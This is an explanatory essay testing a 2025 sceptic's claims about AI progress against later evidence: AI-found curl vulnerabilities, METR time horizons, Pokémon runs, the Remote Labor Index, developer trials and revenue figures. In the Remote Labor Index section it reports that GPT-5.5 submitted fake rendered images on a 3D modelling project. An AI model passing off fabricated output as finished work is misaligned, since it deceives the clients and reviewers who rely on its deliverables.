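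The most careful public assessment, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos and partly because several older tests were almost saturated.

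The index is strong evidence of progress in exploitation, but it doesn't measure much of what Valentine was testing. Several of its benchmarks describe the flaw to the model, which removes much of what he considered hard. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so the gap he had complained about still existed 15 months later.

To assess vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI had to rely on field results. It counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending had also jumped, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have produced much of the increase if companies had used them as heavily. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed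 budget. The clearer gains were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

### The scan of curl in May 2026

Stenberg's results with the same model were much less dramatic. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's programme offered him access, but the access never arrived and someone else eventually ran the scan for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and nearly all of them were real.

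Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools. But he also wrote that all modern models were good at this work and much better than traditional analysers.

The count understates the model's ability, because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. For example, if a program has 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, an early tool that finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones will find 74, which the maintainers then fix. A better tool that finds 95% of easy flaws and 40% of hard ones would have found 84 if it had gone first. But only eight easy and 18 hard flaws are left when it goes second, so it finds about 15 and looks worse than the early tool.

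The Mythos scan evidently missed flaws in curl that other tools could find. The June release that was due to fix the one vulnerability Mythos had found fixed 18 vulnerabilities in total, a record for curl, according to AISLE (2026). AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest security issue ever reported in the project. The Mythos scan was a single run by an outsider, so it does not show how much Mythos could have found with more time or a better harness.

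### ZeroPath's claim about the harness

ZeroPath used the scan to argue that the harness around a model mattered more than the model. Walker (2026), in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, compared the nearly 170 issues fixed in 2025 with the one vulnerability Mythos found. Walker wrote that ZeroPath had used six-month-old models in a harness it had "spent years perfecting", though the company was less than two years old.

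The headline comparison is unfair because ZeroPath had searched the code first, and because its 170 findings were mostly ordinary bugs, of which Mythos also found about 20. Walker conceded that Mythos was probably a substantial improvement in raw ability to find vulnerabilities.

Walker's other evidence was an earlier ZeroPath test of Opus 4.6. The company showed the model single functions containing known real vulnerabilities and asked only whether there were any. The model detected about 28.5% of them, with a "massive false positive rate" and answers that changed from one run to the next. The test shows that a naive prompt gives poor results, but not how much ZeroPath's harness adds, because Walker gave no score for the full product on the same functions. The model also saw only one function at a time, whereas an agent such as Claude Code could have read the rest of the program.

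AISLE later produced better evidence that the whole system matters. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. ZeroPath's scanner had no new findings either. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports. Within days curl's team had accepted six of them as low-severity CVEs, entries in the standard public list of vulnerabilities.

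Here the tools examined nearly the same code at nearly the same time, and the maintainers judged the results. But Fort did not name AISLE's model, so a different model may have contributed. AISLE also contributed human expertise. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credited the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person had found in curl, and praised the "team of skilled humans" behind the findings. By September that team included Rogers, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 25 September 2026.

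### Reports to curl by November 2026

In 2025, curl received two or three security reports a week. For several days in October 2026 it received about 10 a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October. The release earlier that month fixed 24 vulnerabilities, according to his newsletter of 16 October, and one of them could in principle have let an attacker run code on a victim's machine, though only after a long series of unlucky events.

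In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that reporters had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports from the last few months. Curl had stopped paying bounties on 1 February, which may have driven away careless reporters hoping for money but can't explain why accurate reports then multiplied. Reporters used many different tools and harnesses, so better models are the most likely common cause. This is stronger evidence of model progress than any one company's results.

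Models remained much worse at judging whether a bug was a security problem. On 5 November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important free software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not appear to disclose which model the service uses. The table compares the maintainers' verdicts on these claims, reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), with their verdicts on the Mythos scan.

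| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a flaw | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, but only five described a vulnerability, all of low severity. One of the four mistaken reports recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it described. Curl had recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities, which partly explains why so few of the real problems qualified. Even so, 80% of the reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

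The scanner did worst at inferring an application's security model, which Valentine had named as one of the hard parts of pentesting. Its exaggerated reports also resemble the "potential" problems he had complained about, although they usually pointed to something actually wrong. Stenberg noted that human reporters also struggle to tell bugs from vulnerabilities.

Mistaken reports take up a lot of their recipients' time. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days. At two hours each, 45 reports take one person more than two working weeks. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the strain had already led curl to handle reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone could help. Most of the problems the OSS Scanner found were ones no user had ever run into,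 and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

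## How the post's own tests of progress turned out

Valentine also wrote that he would judge future progress almost exclusively by benchmarks like Claude Plays Pokémon, by how models handled long tasks of the kind an employer gives an employee, and by his own experience in Cursor, an AI code editor. He complained that Humanity's Last Exam did not test whether a model could finish jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and bet that the first model to saturate the exam would still be "unemployable as a software engineer".

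### Claude Plays Pokémon

Claude Plays Pokémon is a public stream in which Claude plays *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game from the 1990s. Valentine liked the test because a player needs to recall things learned half an hour earlier, while a model could remember only what it had written down for itself.

He called the early results "unsurprisingly bad". A commenter who followed the stream wrote that Claude was far behind the commenter's seven-year-old, and another said it got stuck in loops and relearned the same things dozens of times. Newer versions of Claude got further, but commenters warned that the results depended heavily on the harness and on how much of the published walkthroughs a model had memorised.

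In May 2025, less than two months after the post, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a near-identical game. The run took 813 hours, and a second run with an adjusted harness took about half that, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. An independent developer had built the harness, which supplied information from the game's memory as text and had separate agents for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles, so it did some of the work that Claude had failed at. Although Gemini completed Valentine's test, Google reported that the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, which is the weakness he had pointed to.

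Finishing the game therefore shows less than he had hoped. A fair comparison would give each model the same harness, count its actions and use a game with no published walkthrough.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a standard measure of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

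p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model should succeed on half of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

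| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (as later corrected) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR reported in March 2025, the best model of November 2026 would have had a horizon of about six hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

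The recent figures are imprecise because METR ran short of difficult tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. For Opus 4.6 it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put more weight on the number of long tasks the model solved. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update used a new suite with much longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

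### Memory, context and the small sample

Valentine worried that METR's tasks favoured an agent with no long-term memory. One task, which took a person about an hour, was to write a decoder from a set of example files, and a model could load all the files into its context. Fixing a bug in a large project might also take one of its engineers an hour, but the engineer would draw on months of familiarity with the code. Another LessWrong user replied that the bias could run the other way, since a model's context holds far more than a person's working memory.

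METR largely accepts Valentine's description of the tasks. It designs them to be self-contained and compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. It also says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

This affects the level of the horizon more than its growth. Suppose people who know a project work four times as fast as newcomers. A model with a four-hour horizon measured against newcomers would have a one-hour horizon measured against the project's own staff, but both figures would double at the same rate. The growth rate would mislead only if models were improving faster on self-contained tasks than on work that depends on memory.

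According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original paper scored above 30% on the messiest half of the tasks. METR responds that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed greatly between them.

Another criticism, made in *How to game the METR plot*, is that 14 samples are too few to support large conclusions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four hours, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. A handful of different tasks could have changed that figure a lot. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Two months later METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact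 of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The trend has held up better than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

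A statistical critique helps explain Valentine's own experience. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. METR had estimated the time horizons of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at roughly 18 and 28 minutes, so the October 2024 upgrade may have been a small gain in ability, as Valentine found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is longer than 30 minutes, which makes the "even smaller bump" he got from that model harder to reconcile with METR's data.

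### Tasks that need judgement

For its November 2026 update, METR added open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on the design task, where METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" after rating every model clearly below it a year earlier.

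These results fit the explanation commenters gave Valentine in 2025, that labs train models mostly on problems with checkable answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall did not surprise him. METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast models are catching up.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is almost exactly the Upwork test that Valentine wanted. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 real projects from Upwork freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the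 AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects where they decide a client would.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported these scores in July 2026, in 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The best score rose more than sixfold in about eight months, but the leading model still failed more than 80% of the projects. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

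The harness changed as well as the models. The newer one included a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opened the files and sent faulty work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. The projects were worth just over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each acceptable delivery would have cost about $930, not counting the cost of paying a person to check it. The score can therefore rise sixfold before the model saves the client money.

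Checking is expensive because AI reviewers did it badly, overestimating GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. 新智元 also reported that tasks that take humans longer were not reliably harder for AI on these projects, although METR's measure relies on that relationship. A horizon of one work week in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can finish a two-day animation.

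The freelance market has changed less than one might expect from the scores. Clients are evidently still paying people, though partly for different work. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied more than two million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the job categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, history and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

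### Programmers and researchers at work

The best experiment on the models available when Valentine wrote his post supports him. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

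The trial also shows that impressions of productivity are unreliable. In the LessWrong discussion of METR's time horizons, one person reported that research engineers claimed to work more than three times as fast with AI, while a programmer who used AI most days guessed 1.5 times, or perhaps two times in a good week. Valentine's impression of how much new models helped his developers could have been just as wrong, in either direction.

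METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and discussed it in February 2026, the month its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR distrusted both estimates because some developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Those choices probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most.

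Tests of whole code changes have also become stricter. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. Many fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified had failed to meet that standard. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score among the models it compared.

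OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) comes closest to Valentine's test of tasks given to an employee, because it covers tasks that OpenAI's researchers actually gave to AI agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

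Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates real ability. According to Faisal, Naam found a horizon at an 80% success rate of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from METR's chart would suggest hours. The 16-minute horizon is compatible with OpenAI's 46% success rate on the longer tasks if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve above to both figures, assuming the longer tasks typically take three hours, gives k of about 0.65.

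OpenAI's figures also give a rough estimate of how fast the agents improved. METR's curve models the odds of success as (h/t)^k, where t is the task's length, h is the length at which agents succeed half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Between March and October, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which multiplied the odds by 2.85. If k is 1, the horizon h doubled every 4.6 months, and if k is 0.65, it doubled about every three months. So the agents at OpenAI were much less capable on real work than METR's chart implies, but they seem to have been improving about as fast. This estimate is uncertain mainly because researchers chose which tasks to delegate. They may have learned to pick tasks the agents could do, which would exaggerate the improvement, or started delegating harder ones, which would hide some of it.

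### The bet on Humanity's Last Exam

Valentine bet that a model could master Humanity's Last Exam and still lack what a software engineer needs, above all a memory better than a scratchpad. No model came near the exam's ceiling in 2025, so the outcome of the bet depended on a model from 2026 or later.

If "employable" means only that companies will pay for a model's engineering work while people supervise it, he would lose the bet if any such model existed. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is as much as a company might pay a senior engineer, although OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

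Valentine more likely meant that a company could hire the model in place of a person. The model would have to learn a codebase over months, take on whatever work came up, and know when a job was finished or when to ask for help. On that reading, he was still ahead in December 2026. An engineer who completed 46% of half-day tasks without help, and only a quarter in one important area, would soon lose the job. The bet was also about what the exam measures, and he was right about that, because a high score on academic questions doesn't show whether a maintainer would merge the model's code.

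### Revenue and productivity

Valentine's broadest claim was that the reported gains did not reflect economic usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in December 2025, writing that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted but more useful only as fast as the sceptics had. He thought companies would quickly adopt a model that could do an employee's job, so slow adoption was a sign that models still lacked abilities the job required. Many programmers had a different experience that winter. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80% of it in December.

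Customers' spending is evidence for the programmers' view. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Companies don't usually increase their spending twelvefold on a product that is no more useful than the year before, though some of that money surely went on failed experiments.

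The economist Jason Furman nevertheless called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. Those gains come from building and investing in AI, not from workers producing more with it.

Both findings can be true because the US economy is large. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, about 0.2% of an economy of more than $30 trillion, and some of its customers are abroad. The benefits are also concentrated in a few occupations. If AI made 3% of workers 20% more productive, and those workers produced an average amount, total output would rise by 0.6%. Spread over two years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal variation in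 productivity growth.
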